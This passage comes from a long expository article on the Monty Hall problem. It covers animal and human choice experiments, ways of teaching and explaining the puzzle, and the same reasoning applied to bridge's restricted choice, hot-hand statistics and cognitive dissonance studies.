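Another laboratory did not find the same gap between birds and people in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children* (Mazur and Kahlbaugh, 2012). According to Watzek and colleagues' summary, pigeons and students both switched about 70% of the time, and the children did so to some extent, with large differences between individuals. The 16 children, aged three to five, played 50 games on a computer to win a fun picture. Their switching rate did not differ reliably from the students'.

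Mazur and Kahlbaugh think a main obstacle is that players find it hard to tell the two rates of reward apart. This fits experiments in which researchers made switching win more or less often than the usual 2/3 of the time. Saenen and colleagues report that people switched more when switching won more often. But players who match their rate of switching to how often it wins would do the same, so these experiments do not show why people fail to switch every time.

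In 2013, Klein, Evans, Schultz and Beran compared seven rhesus macaques with 15 students. Each player used a joystick to pick one of three black squares on a screen. One of the other squares then moved aside to reveal a red one, which meant no prize, and the player chose again. The students played up to 500 games in an hour. Three of the seven macaques and five of the 15 students eventually switched most of the time. Neither species began with a strong tendency to stay.

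Watzek and colleagues later simplified the game. They drew a border around the player's first choice and told students only how to move the cursor and what the winning and losing sounds meant. A hundred students, 24 capuchin monkeys and seven macaques, five of them from the 2013 study, played with three or eight circles. All three species learned to switch at high rates, and the students did so slightly sooner and more often than the monkeys. Watzek and colleagues suspect that even a few sentences of instruction encourage people to reason about the game instead of following the results, though the clearer display may also have helped.

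After the computer task, the students read the ordinary puzzle on paper. Only 20% of the 162 who did not already know it chose to switch. Some of them had done an unrelated computer task, and the students who had just played hundreds of games did no better than the rest. Some players may not have connected the circles on the screen with the doors and car in the puzzle, but those who understood why switching won should have been more likely to do so.

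### Why people learn slowly

Players can learn from earlier games only if they remember them accurately. Petrocelli and Harris had 47 students play 60 games each in one experiment and 65 students do the same in another. Saenen and colleagues report that students were more likely to think they would have won with the other choice after losing by switching than after losing by staying. When asked about their results afterwards, the students overestimated how often they had switched and lost. The regret that can keep people from switching in a single game therefore also seems to distort what they remember of many games.

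Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty found a similar imbalance when people watched someone else play. According to Tubau and colleagues, participants watched a fictitious player in a rigged game before taking their own turn. When switching had won 90% of the time, fewer than half switched, but when staying had won 90% of the time, all of them stayed.

A running score should help if memory is part of the problem. In an experiment included in Saenen and colleagues' review, 68 students played 80 games with cards and saw an updated score after each one. The score appeared as either counts or percentages, and either as a single total or separately for staying and switching. Switching increased most among students who saw separate counts, such as 20 wins out of 30 for switching and 7 out of 20 for staying. A single total is much less useful because it does not show which choice the wins came from.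 Even students who saw separate counts rarely gave the correct probabilities.

Communication and competition can also encourage switching. In *Do Institutions Promote Rationality?*, Slembeck and Tyran (2002) had 93 students play 40 games each, either alone or in groups of three who could talk to each other. Some earned money for their own results, and others for doing better than their rivals. Switching was most common when students could talk and also had to compete. Slembeck and Tyran write that these conditions can eliminate the anomaly "entirely". If that means everyone always switched, it slightly overstates the result, because Saenen and colleagues found no study with feedback, including this one, in which people switched every time. The experiment also recorded only choices, so it doesn't show whether the players understood why switching works. In a group, one member could notice that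 switching wins more often, and the other two could simply copy that member.

### Reward and understanding

Pigeons can succeed at the game without understanding the puzzle. A bird sometimes stays and sometimes switches, and because switching brings food twice as often in the standard game, the bird learns to switch more. The same process explains why the other birds learned to stay in the reversed game.

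Herbranson and Schroeder also tried a version in which neither choice was better. The computer turned off one of the two unpecked keys at random, even if it was the prize key, in which case the bird could not win. This is the game with the ignorant host, in which staying and switching each win a third of all trials. After 30 days, one of the six birds always switched, four nearly always stayed and one did some of each. The researchers compare this to B. F. Skinner's "superstitious" pigeons, which received food at arbitrary times and repeated whatever they happened to be doing when it came. A bird that was lucky a few times when it stayed would stay more often and then get most of its food for staying.

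The birds' individual records in the standard game support the same conclusion. By the last day, four of them began nearly every trial on the left key and two on the right. They had learned to peck a favourite key and then a different one. When Zentall, Case and Collins made the first choice for their pigeons in 2015, the birds did not learn to switch, while birds that chose for themselves did. Watzek and colleagues explain that a bird with only one free peck may have used it on its favourite key. People show the opposite pattern in single games, switching more when they don't make the first pick themselves. Birds and people may therefore have different reasons even when they make the same choice.

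National Geographic's *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma* concludes that pigeons succeed because they "don't over-think the problem", and that education seems to make people worse at it. The second claim is based on a finding that a few eighth-graders, but almost no university students, saw that switching was better. Later evidence is mixed. In the experiment with 3, 10 or 50 cups, older students switched less often than younger ones with three cups but more often with ten. Secondary school and university students were also more likely than primary school pupils to say afterwards that switching was the best policy.

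A discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma*, includes the better criticism that the result may have little to do with the puzzle. The students did about as badly when staying was the right policy, so reluctance to switch cannot have been their problem. The criticism seems right, because nobody had told the students how the computer chose which square to remove, and they could not have worked out the answer by reasoning. The experiment compared how birds and people respond to rewards, but did not test whether people can reason about a host whose rules they know.

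People who learn to switch often cannot explain it. Tubau and colleagues describe players who noticed that switching won more often and decided that the computer program was biased towards switching, while still believing that the two choices should have equal chances. In another study, only one of 17 people could describe the best strategy after about 250 games, and that person did not say why it worked.

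Herbranson and Schroeder suggest that Erdős accepted the answer only once he approached the problem "like a pigeon", by watching a simulation. But in Vazsonyi's fuller account, Erdős was still dissatisfied after the simulation, until Graham explained the reason for the answer.

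## Teaching with the puzzle, 1991 to the present

The puzzle reached classrooms while the *Parade* dispute was still going on. In February 1991, vos Savant set pupils to work on it with pennies and paper cups. In April, the *Mathematics Teacher*, a journal for American schoolteachers, published J. Michael Shaughnessy and Thomas Dick's lesson "Monty's Dilemma: Should You Stick or Switch?", which moves from guesses to trials and then to theory. University teachers also use the puzzle. Devadas and Lehman introduce tree diagrams with it, and many textbooks put it in the chapter on Bayes' theorem. Gill criticises this practice because authors tend to supply whatever probabilities the method needs.

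Popular books on rational thinking also use the puzzle. In the extract from *Rationality* (2021) printed by Behavioral Scientist, Pinker uses it to distinguish probability from propensity, an object's physical tendency to behave in a certain way. A probability also depends on what someone knows. If Pinker tosses a coin and peeks at it, the chance of heads is 1/2 for the reader and 1 or 0 for him. People who miss this know that opening a door cannot move the car, and conclude that it cannot change the chances either.

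A teacher writing in Lawyers, Guns & Money (*The Monty Hall problem and counter-intuitive teaching*, 2009) found that students often resist the answer even after a fairly detailed analysis. Teachers have therefore collected many explanations, and some of the most persuasive leave out why the answer is true.

### Trying the explanations on an ignorant host

Rosenthal tested one popular explanation by changing the host while keeping everything the player sees the same, and this test also works on the other popular explanations. If the host doesn't know where the car is and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time. An explanation that still gives 2/3 in this case must have left out the host's knowledge.

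| Explanation | Answer it gives for the ignorant host | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The first door's chance stays at 1/3 | 2/3 | No |
| Switching gets you two doors for one | 2/3 | No |
| Imagine a million doors | Almost certain to win by switching | No, unless the story includes the host's knowledge |
| Count the three places the car can be | 2/3 | No |
| Count games, including what the host does in each | 1/2 | Yes |
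| Simulate the game | 1/2 | Yes, if the simulated host also opens doors blindly |
| Odds form of Bayes' theorem | 1/2 | Yes |

BetterExplained's *Understanding the Monty Hall Problem* gives a lively version of the first explanation. A player who always sticks with the first door cannot do better than a one-in-three chance, even if Monty performs "a voodoo rain dance", so the other door must have the remaining 2/3. The limit on sticking also holds with a host who doesn't know where the car is, but the other door no longer has the full 2/3, because that host exposes the car in about a third of all games.

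The two-for-one explanation fails in the same games. If the host opens a door and finds the car, someone who owned both of the other doors would win, but a player who can only switch to the remaining closed door would lose.

The million-door version depends on the host knowing where the car is, which is easy to forget because the picture is so striking. If an ignorant host opened 999,998 doors at random and never found the car, the last two doors would be equally likely to hide it, like the last two tickets in Adams's lottery. BetterExplained avoids this confusion by describing the host as a filter, who leaves the player to choose between a random door out of 100 and the best of the other 99. Pinker asks readers to picture the host scanning the doors for the car as he decides which one to leave closed. Told this way, the story plainly doesn't apply to a host who can't see behind the doors,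 although it doesn't give the right answer for that case either.

The table of three car positions can't distinguish one host from another because it has no place for a host who reveals the car. A card game described by Tubau and colleagues gives a better count. The player takes one of three cards, an ace, a 7 and an 8. An opponent, John, gets the other two and always shows one that is not the ace. In six typical games, John holds the ace and the 7 twice, the ace and the 8 twice, and the 7 and the 8 twice. He shows the 7 in both games where he holds the ace and the 7, and in one of the games where he holds the 7 and the 8. He is therefore hiding the ace in two of the three games in which he shows the 7.

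The same six games give the right answer if John shows a card without looking. He shows the 7 in one of the two games where he has the ace and the 7, and in one of the two where he has the 7 and the 8. He has the ace in only one of the two games where he shows the 7.

Anyone who writes a simulation must decide which door the host opens and what to do with a game in which he reveals the car. Someone who only watches a finished program can skip both decisions and learn only a percentage. A class could avoid this problem by playing vos Savant's cup game twice, once with a host who looks under the cups and once with a host who lifts one without looking, and discarding the games in which the penny appears. The odds form of Bayes' theorem also requires students to specify the host's rule, because they can't fill in the likelihoods without it. Fallis and Lewis call the theorem the gold standard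 for this kind of inference.

Newer analogies can also fail to explain why the host's knowledge matters. Li (2025), in *Understanding the Monty Hall Problem Through a Quantum Measurement Analogy*, compares opening a door to a measurement in physics, after which probability "flows" to the doors still closed. Li says the contestant's door keeps its original chance because the host never measured it. But a host who doesn't know where the car is doesn't measure that door either, and its chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when he reveals a goat. Li knows this and derives correct formulas for both hosts. With *N* doors and one car, if an ignorant host opens *k* doors and finds only goats, every closed door has a chance of 1/(*N* − *k*). For an informed host, Li's formula for winning by switching is the one Ferguson found in 1975. The analogy alone doesn't determine which formula to use, so Li has to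 add that the informed host "forgets" what is behind the doors he leaves closed, although what he remembers afterwards makes no difference to the player.

Teachers can still use short explanations, but most of these need one more clause. The first door's chance stays at 1/3 *because the host was certain to reveal a goat whether or not the car was behind it*, and he has no favourite door that would give anything else away. A student who learns this can see that it doesn't apply to a host who opens doors without knowing where the car is.

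### What convinces people

In *Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer* (2015), Lee and Burns compared three ways of presenting the solution to 120 psychology students at the University of Sydney. They left out students who already knew the puzzle or solved it at the first attempt. One group of 40 read two sentences stating that switching wins in two of the three possible arrangements. A second group also saw a diagram of the arrangements. The third group played 50 simulated games and saw a summary of their wins before reading the same statement.

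The students then rated how convinced they were that switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1 (completely unconvinced) to 5 (completely convinced). The average ratings were 2.18 for the bare statement, 2.80 for the diagram and 3.33 for the simulation. The diagram and the simulation were both more convincing than the statement, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. Even after 50 games and a written answer, the average rating was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

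Students who were better with numbers were less convinced by the bare statement, as were those who did better on a short test of resisting obvious wrong answers. This seems reasonable, because the two sentences don't explain what is wrong with the argument for 1/2, and someone who has thought about that argument has more reason to doubt the answer. With the simulation, students who were good with numbers no longer appeared to be less convinced, and with the diagram, the same was true of the more reflective students. These patterns need repeating, since each group had 40 people. Lee and Burns had expected numerate people to resist partly because of the *Parade* letters, which they misread. They took 65% to be the share of all the letters that came from universities, when it was the share of university letters that disagreed with vos Savant.

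People can be convinced of the answer without understanding it. The simulation persuaded people most, but players in longer experiments have learned to switch while blaming a biased computer program. Finding out whether people understand requires asking them for their reasons.

### Teaching people to give the reason

Krauss and Wang's *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem* (2003) combined four changes to the wording, each aimed at a different obstacle. Participants imagined themselves as the host, who can see where the car is. They considered every arrangement of the car and goats. They gave their answers as natural frequencies, stating in how many of the three arrangements the contestant would win by staying and by switching. They read that the host opened another door and revealed a goat, but not which door he opened.

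Krauss and Wang counted a justification as correct only if the person gave the 2/3 chance and showed clearly where it came from. They had separate categories for people who felt that switching was better but couldn't prove it, and for people who switched although they thought it made no difference. Of the 67 people who read the ordinary version, 3% gave a correct justification, compared with 38% of the 34 who read the new version. Tubau and colleagues report that about half of the people who read the new version saw that switching was better, so some of them made the right choice without correctly justifying it.

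This is a large improvement for a change of wording, but the fourth change also made the question easier. Without a door number, people no longer had to work out what the host's opening door 3 in particular implied. Morgan and colleagues would have said that these people were answering the unconditional question. A student could also earn full marks by clearly counting the three arrangements, without noticing that the count depends on the host's knowledge. A further question about a host who doesn't know where the car is would have shown which students had noticed.

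Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang (2003)*, Kemmann (2024) describes an online version that John Wilcox ran in 2018. Only 19 of the 42 participants provided usable data, and none of them gave a correct justification with either wording. The sample was too small to be conclusive, and participants could not submit drawings, which may matter because the puzzle is hard to work through mentally.

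Kemmann repeated the experiment with 100 people, who worked on paper and could send in photographs of their notes. He renamed the host Maeve and replaced the car with a suitcase of money to make the answer harder to look up. Afterwards he asked participants whether they had reached the answer on their own, partly to catch anyone who had used AI. He kept 75 of them in the analysis. The new wording again produced more correct justifications, but the difference was smaller. It was 0.54, compared with 0.98 in the original experiment, on a standard measure where 0.5 is a medium difference between two percentages and 0.8 a large one. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about 4.5% of the time. The effect is probably real, but the original experiment may well have overstated it.

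Other studies had similar results. Tubau and Alonso turned the puzzle into a card game between two opponents and asked some of their 60 participants to write down each player's possible cards before answering. Tubau and colleagues report that nobody gave a correct justification in the ordinary version, 25% did in the card game, and 60% did when they also had to write out the possibilities. In a later study, a description of six specific games helped more than the same explanation in words such as "always" and "half of the times", while a diagram made no difference.

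Krauss and Wang also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new problems. According to Saenen and colleagues, none of the participants could solve the ordinary puzzle mathematically at the start. Those who then studied a solution that used either natural frequencies or a list of possible cases did better than an untrained group on the three prisoners problem and on a version with four doors. A solution with three arrangements worked better than one with six, which might mean that simpler pictures are best. But Tubau and colleagues suspect that the question may have asked for an answer "out of 3", which would have given the people who saw six cases an extra step.

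Practice without explanation carries over less well. In an experiment by Franco-Watkins and colleagues, people who had played 30 rounds with ten cards were more likely to switch in a final game with ten doors than in one with three, and few in any group gave the right probabilities. When Burns and Wieth instead explained several problems with the same structure, including their boxing story, people switched more often on the standard puzzle and more got the probability right.

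DiBattista built a computer lesson that combined practice with explanation. His 189 students could play with three doors or 20 as often as they liked. The program kept a running score for staying and for switching, and offered explanations of what the host was doing. After five weeks, the students answered a six-door version on paper. Saenen and colleagues report that the students often switched and could often explain why.

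That is a better outcome than in most experiments with repeated play, but DiBattista did not vary any part of the lesson, so nobody can tell whether the score, the 20 doors or the explanations caused it. Four weeks later he also gave the students the original puzzle. Saenen and colleagues discount that result because by then the students could have repeated what the program had taught them.

In the most recent of these experiments, Wilcox asks people to imagine a series of games and count what the host does in them. He reports a large increase in correct probabilities. His method addresses the likelihoods directly by having people consider how often the host would have opened this door in each case, a step that the three-arrangement count leaves out.

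### Comparing two hosts

If students overlook the host's rule, a teacher might show them two hosts with different rules. Idson, Chugh and colleagues (2004) tried this with students at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Overcoming Focusing Failures in Competitive Environments*. One host always opened an empty box and offered a switch. The other, "mean Monty", was hostile to the contestant, so the right answer with him was to stay.

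One group of 46 read the two versions one after the other. Another group of 49 saw them side by side and, before answering, wrote down the key difference and whether it should affect the advice.

| Host | Correct, one after the other | Correct, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty box | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Mean Monty | 78.3% | 93.9% |

The comparison did not improve answers to the standard puzzle. Saenen and colleagues say that it produced more correct answers, but that is true only of the version with the mean host. Even that result is hard to interpret, because most people stay anyway, and a student who would refuse every offer gets the mean Monty version right without understanding it.

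Idson and colleagues were more interested in whether the training would help with a different problem. In it, a buyer makes an offer for a company whose shares are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. The company will be worth 50% more under the buyer's management. Its present owners will learn the true value before they reply, and will accept only a higher offer. Most people offer between $50 and $75, reasoning that the shares are worth $50 on average and would be worth $75 to the buyer.

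The buyer's best offer is nothing. If the buyer offers $60 and the owners accept, the shares must be worth less than $60 to them, or $30 on average. The shares are then worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 a share on average. Any accepted offer brings back, on average, only three-quarters of what the buyer pays. Acceptance is bad news for the buyer, just as an offer to switch from mean Monty is bad news for the contestant, because in both cases someone who knows the truth has chosen to go ahead.

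Of 51 students with no training, 13.7% solved the company problem, compared with 32.6% of those who had read about the two hosts one after the other and 38.8% of those who had compared them side by side. The difference between the two trained groups could be due to chance, so reading about both hosts may have been enough without a direct comparison. Another 46 students worked through four unrelated brain-teasers instead, and 21.7% solved the company problem, which suggests that practice with tricky puzzles does not fully explain the trained groups' better results.

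This is rare evidence that the puzzle can improve people's reasoning about something else. The improvement can't all be attributed to the puzzle, since the trained students had also worked on a pair of problems about dividing money among six people. Most of these students still made an offer that would lose money.

### Who solves it

*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports a study that gave several famous reasoning problems to 2,643 pupils in Luxembourg, aged 16 to 18. The researchers left out the ordinary version of the Monty Hall problem because they thought it was too hard. Instead, they showed the pupils pictures of all three arrangements and asked in how many of them the contestant should switch. On this version, 67% answered correctly. That would be a surprisingly high share for the ordinary version, but these pupils only had to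 finish a count that the researchers had set up.

Success on this version correlated with mathematical skill (0.33) and reading skill (0.32), on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with general intelligence was weaker (0.12), but the reasoning test that measured intelligence was short and not very reliable, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are.

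Between 2% and 16% of pupils solved each of the problems the researchers had not simplified, and good mathematicians did little or no better than the rest. Bruckmaier and colleagues conclude that skill helps only once a problem is presented clearly enough for people to use it. This fits the experience of vos Savant's critics, whose training did not prevent their mistakes, but it remains a guess for the Monty Hall problem itself because nobody in Luxembourg tried the original version. The study also suggests that a teacher with a mixed-ability class should check how pupils read a problem as carefully as their arithmetic. Natural frequencies may help most in such a class. Saenen and colleagues describe a study by Tubau in which natural frequencies improved the answers of people with weaker mathematical skills but made no difference to those with stronger ones.

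### What the puzzle teaches about evidence

BetterExplained concludes that "the more you know, the better your decision", and that new information should make people reconsider. This is too vague to solve the puzzle, since people who answer 1/2 have also reconsidered. The odds form gives a more useful lesson, that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Pinker's distinction between probability and propensity explains how the chances can change while the car stays where it is, but calculating the change requires the likelihoods.

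The puzzle is a poor way to teach the role of priors in Bayes' theorem. Its three priors are equal, so they cancel, and a student can get full marks without using them. Bruckmaier and colleagues give a standard medical example in which the prior matters. Of 10,000 women screened for breast cancer, 100 have the disease. The test is positive for 80 of those 100 and for 950 of the 9,900 who are healthy. A positive result is about eight times as likely in a woman with cancer, but only 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have it, or about 8%. A student who had learned from the three doors to compare only likelihoods would greatly overestimate the chance of cancer. The two examples belong in the same lesson because people who get the doors wrong usually neglect the likelihoods, while people who get the test wrong often neglect the prior.

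Teachers also have to state the host's rules, because without them the puzzle has no answer. This removes the part of the problem that is hardest outside the classroom, where people often have to judge what kind of source their evidence came from. Pinker remarks that the host is odd because he knows everything, including the player's pick, and chooses what to reveal accordingly, whereas most clues in the world do not depend on who is looking for them.

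The puzzle can be extended to include uncertainty about the host. Suppose a player sees a goat and thinks it equally likely that the host knew where the car was or that he opened a door blindly. Over 300 games with each host, the first reveals a goat in all 300 and the second in about 200. Switching wins about 200 of the first group and 100 of the second, so the chance of winning is 300 out of 500, or 3/5. Seeing the goat also raises the odds that the host knew where the car was from even to 3:2. These results depend on the assumption of even starting odds, and a student who also considered a hostile host possible would get a different answer.

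## The same reasoning in bridge, psychology experiments and altered puzzles, 1989 to 2026

Bridge players knew the reasoning behind the Monty Hall problem before the puzzle was set on a game show, and they call it the principle of restricted choice. When a player plays one of two equally useful cards, that player becomes less likely to hold the other. Wikipedia's *Principle of restricted choice* cites a statement of the rule that Jeff Rubens published in 1964, eleven years before Selvin's letters.

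### A queen falls

In bridge, two pairs of players compete to win tricks. Each player plays one card to a trick, following suit if possible, and the highest card usually wins. One player, the declarer, also plays their partner's cards, which lie face up on the table and are called the dummy.

Suppose the declarer and dummy have nine spades between them, with the ace, king and ten in the dummy. The opponents, West and East, have the other four: the queen, jack, three and two. The declarer leads a low spade, West plays the two, the declarer plays the dummy's ace, and East plays the queen. The declarer leads another low spade and West plays the three.

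Only the jack is still missing. If East has it, the declarer should play the king, which will capture it. If West has it, the declarer should play the ten, which will win because East has no spades left.

East has the queen and no other spade in about 6.2% of all deals, and exactly the queen and jack in about 6.8%. The king therefore looks slightly better. But an East with only the queen had to play it, while an East with both cards could have played either. If East chooses between them at random, the calculation looks like this:

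| East's spades | Share of deals | Chance that East plays the queen | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen alone | 6.2% | 1 | 6.2% |
| Queen and jack | 6.8% | 1/2 | 3.4% |
| Jack alone | 6.2% | 0 | 0 |

The queen was alone in 6.2 out of every 9.6 such deals, or about 65%, so the declarer should play the ten. *Restricted Choice*, an article on the bridge player Larry Cohen's website, gives the same advice and compares the play to the Monty Hall problem. The likelihoods are the same as for the three doors, and the odds are slightly below 2:1 only because the priors are not quite equal.

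East's habits matter in the same way as the host's door preference. If the declarer knows that East always plays the queen from queen and jack, both likelihoods are 1, and the king becomes the better play by about 52% to 48%. A defender with both cards should therefore vary which one they play.

### Martin's trap

In 1989, a year before the *Parade* column, the magazine *Bridge Today* published an article by Phillip Martin that opens with a game show. Monty Hall offers the player $20,000 for door 1, which has a 1/3 chance of hiding $100,000. The player refuses because the door is worth about $33,333 on average. Monty then deliberately opens a losing door and raises his offer to $40,000. The player sells, though the audience shouts "No!" This is the right choice because door 1 still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the money. If Monty had opened that losing door at random, the chance would have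 risen to 1/2, and the player should have kept door 1 because it would have been worth $50,000 on average.

Martin describes the audience's mistake as "treating biased information as random", and thinks bridge players make the same mistake when they count cards. Suppose West leads a spade to the first trick, and the declarer works out that West began with five spades and East with three. That leaves eight unknown cards in West's hand and ten in East's, so the odds seem to be 5:4 that East has the queen of clubs. This would be correct if West had picked a suit at random. But West led spades because they were West's longest suit, so West was likely to have more of them than East.

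Martin estimates that a suit West chose for its length splits about 4½ to 3½ on average. A 5–3 split is therefore only slightly more uneven than expected, so he counts East as having one extra unknown card instead of two.

In another of Martin's deals, the mistake leads to the worst possible play. West leads a heart from a four-card suit and East has only two hearts, so counting unknown cards again suggests that East is more likely to have the queen of clubs. But the lead also suggests that West has no suit longer than four cards, which leaves more room in West's hand for clubs. Martin calculates that playing as if West has the queen works 67% of the time, and playing as if East has it works only 46% of the time. These figures assume that West reliably leads the longest suit, the kind of protocol Shafer thought any such calculation needs.

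In a later note, Martin wrote that he had never known a bridge player to have any difficulty with the Monty Hall problem. He thinks this is because mathematicians learn not to assume anything unstated, while people who play games have to make assumptions about their opponents all the time. He gives another example from the radio show *Car Talk*. Tom tells Ray that three of the first five US presidents died on the fourth of July. Ray concludes that the fifth, James Monroe, must be one of the three, because otherwise Tom would have made the more impressive claim that three of the first four did. The conclusion is reasonable if Tom was trying to impress him, but in a logic exam Ray could not safely assume that.

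Martin's experience is only an anecdote, and his article is about a mistake that he says some bridge players make. In *The Monty Hall Trap Stolen from Bridgewinners* (2013), an online discussion of the article, one player remembers hearing the puzzle and answering 2/3 after a little thought, because it was "just like a problem in bridge". Knowing the rule of restricted choice helped with this familiar pattern, but people in the same discussion disagreed about whether the rule applied to Martin's deals.

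### The third colour

Researchers can make the same mistake with their own data. Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand*, connect restricted choice with studies of the "hot hand", the supposed tendency of a basketball player who has just scored to score again. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times, picks at random one of the tosses that came straight after a head, and gets the second toss. If the second toss was tails, the third did not follow a head, so the second was the only one available. If the second toss was heads, the third was available too, and the person would have picked the second only half the time. The second toss is therefore tails with probability 2/3. Over all such picks, heads comes up 5/12 of the time, so a researcher who expects half could miss a real hot hand.

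A similar problem affected experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. Since 1956, psychologists had claimed that people reduce this discomfort after a hard choice by coming to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less. M. Keith Chen, an economist at Yale, argued in a 2008 working paper, *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance*, that every study of the effect had overlooked the possibility that choices simply reveal what people already preferred. Tierney's *And Behind Door No. 1, a Fatal Flaw* (2008) reported the argument in *The New York Times* as another instance of the Monty Hall problem.

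The simplest of these experiments, by Egan, Santos and Bloom, used stickers with four-year-olds and M&Ms with capuchin monkeys. The researchers found three items that a child or monkey seemed to like equally, such as red, blue and green M&Ms, and offered a choice between red and blue. If the child or monkey chose red, they then offered blue and green. They assumed that blue and green would be equally popular unless rejecting blue had made it less attractive. Chen and Risen report in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the children took the item they had rejected only 37% of the time. Children who had been given the first item instead of choosing it took the other item from the first pair 53% of the time.

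But a child may like three colours almost equally and still have a slight order of preference. There are six possible orders.

| Order, best first | Prefers red to blue | Prefers green to blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | Yes | Yes |
| Green, red, blue | Yes | Yes |
| Red, blue, green | Yes | No |
| Green, blue, red | No | Yes |
| Blue, red, green | No | No |
| Blue, green, red | No | No |

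A child who chooses red over blue must have one of the first three orders, and green ranks above blue in two of them. A child whose tastes never changed would therefore choose blue over green one time in three.

The likelihoods again match those for the doors. Blue was certain to lose to red if it was the child's least favourite colour, had an even chance of losing if it was second, and could not lose if it was first. Once blue has lost, it is twice as likely to be last as second. Green beats blue if blue is last but loses to it if blue is second, because red must then be first.

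The children's 37% is close to 1/3, and the other group's 53% is close to the 1/2 expected when no choice reveals a preference. This does not prove that choosing had no effect. The figure of 1/3 assumes that all six orders of preference are equally likely and that children always choose what they prefer. If they sometimes chose carelessly, the expected figure would be between 1/3 and 1/2, and 37% might include a small change in their tastes.

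The error was harder to see in experiments with adults. In a typical experiment, participants rank 15 objects, choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth, and then rank all 15 again. On average, the chosen object rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists took this as a sign that people were justifying their choice. But nobody ranks 15 objects perfectly. Someone who chooses the ninth object over the seventh probably liked it more than the first ranking suggested, and will tend to rank it higher the second time even if their preferences haven't changed.

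Chen and Risen tested this by changing when people chose. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The researchers added the number of places the chosen print rose to the number the rejected one fell. The average was 2.20 places for students who chose between the rankings and 1.75 for those who chose afterwards. Choosing cannot have caused the second group's result, because they had finished both rankings before they chose. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

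In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94, which is weak evidence that choosing itself had some effect.

### Replies and better experiments

Tierney asked whether psychologists needed to reconsider the theory. ScienceBlog's *Sorry New York Times, cognitive dissonance exists* replied that they did not. The theory has other support. *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) describes an early experiment in which researchers paid students to tell someone that a boring task had been interesting. Students who got $1 generally came to believe it, while those who got $20 did not. Chen's criticism does not apply to this experiment, because the researchers did not sort the students by what they had chosen.

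Other replies addressed the mathematics. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated. An extreme case shows why the theorem needs limits. If someone chooses their first-ranked object over their fifteenth, the first cannot rise and the fifteenth cannot fall, so any movement must bring the two closer together. Chen and Risen's criticism is stronger when the two objects start close together, as they did in most of the experiments.

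Selinger and Tapp suggest fixing the experiment by naming the two objects in advance, say a toaster and a hairdryer, and having everyone choose between them. If nobody's tastes change, the first and second rankings are interchangeable, so the chosen object should move up as often as down. They still doubt whether any experiment of this general kind can measure dissonance correctly.

In *Is choice a reliable predictor of choice?*, Chen and Risen (2008) directly answered the psychologists Sagarin and Skowronski, who proposed having people choose blind. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* reports an experiment of this kind by Tali Sharot and colleagues. People thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen had shown only meaningless strings of letters. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed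 they had chosen. Their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) misled people about their choices between photographs of faces. When people accepted that they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, they became more likely to choose it later and rated it as more attractive. An existing preference would have had the opposite effect.

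Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four results from experiments that avoided the error. The average effect was 0.26 on a standard scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An earlier review of the older experiments had found an average of 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies.

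*Does choice change preferences?* criticises the existing research for measuring preferences unreliably, offering choices with nothing at stake and deceiving participants. Still, Chen seems to have been right about the error, and it seems that choosing can change what people like, as the psychologists claimed, though by less than they had thought.

### The golden sheep

*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), by Avena, Bet and Busoni, three mathematicians at the University of Florence, includes a puzzle that someone who has memorised "always switch" will usually lose. Behind three doors are a car and two sheep. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the player wants this "golden" sheep rather than the car. The host knows which doors have sheep but, unlike the player, cannot tell the two sheep apart. The player picks a door,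 and the host opens one of the others that has a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both do. The host reveals the ordinary sheep, and the player must decide whether to switch.

In 300 games, the player's door hides each of the three prizes 100 times.

| Behind the player's door | Host shows the ordinary sheep | Host shows the golden sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 100 | 0 |
| Car | 50 | 50 |
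| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 100 |

The host shows the ordinary sheep in 150 games, and the player already has the golden one in 100 of them. Staying therefore wins with probability 2/3.

The usual reasoning gives this result more quickly. Once the ordinary sheep has been revealed, the two closed doors hide the car and the golden sheep. The car is behind the other door with probability 2/3, so the golden sheep is behind the player's door with the same probability. Staying is also right with the mean host whom Idson and colleagues used in their training, but that host breaks the standard rules, whereas the sheep puzzle changes only the player's goal.

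The popular explanation that the first door's chance cannot change fails here too. The chance that the first door hides the car stays at 1/3, but the chance that it hides the golden sheep rises from 1/3 to 2/3, because the host was certain to show a sheep but not certain to show the ordinary one. If he could tell the sheep apart and always showed the ordinary one when possible, the player would see it in 200 games and already have the golden sheep in 100 of them, so staying and switching would be equally good.

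### Language models

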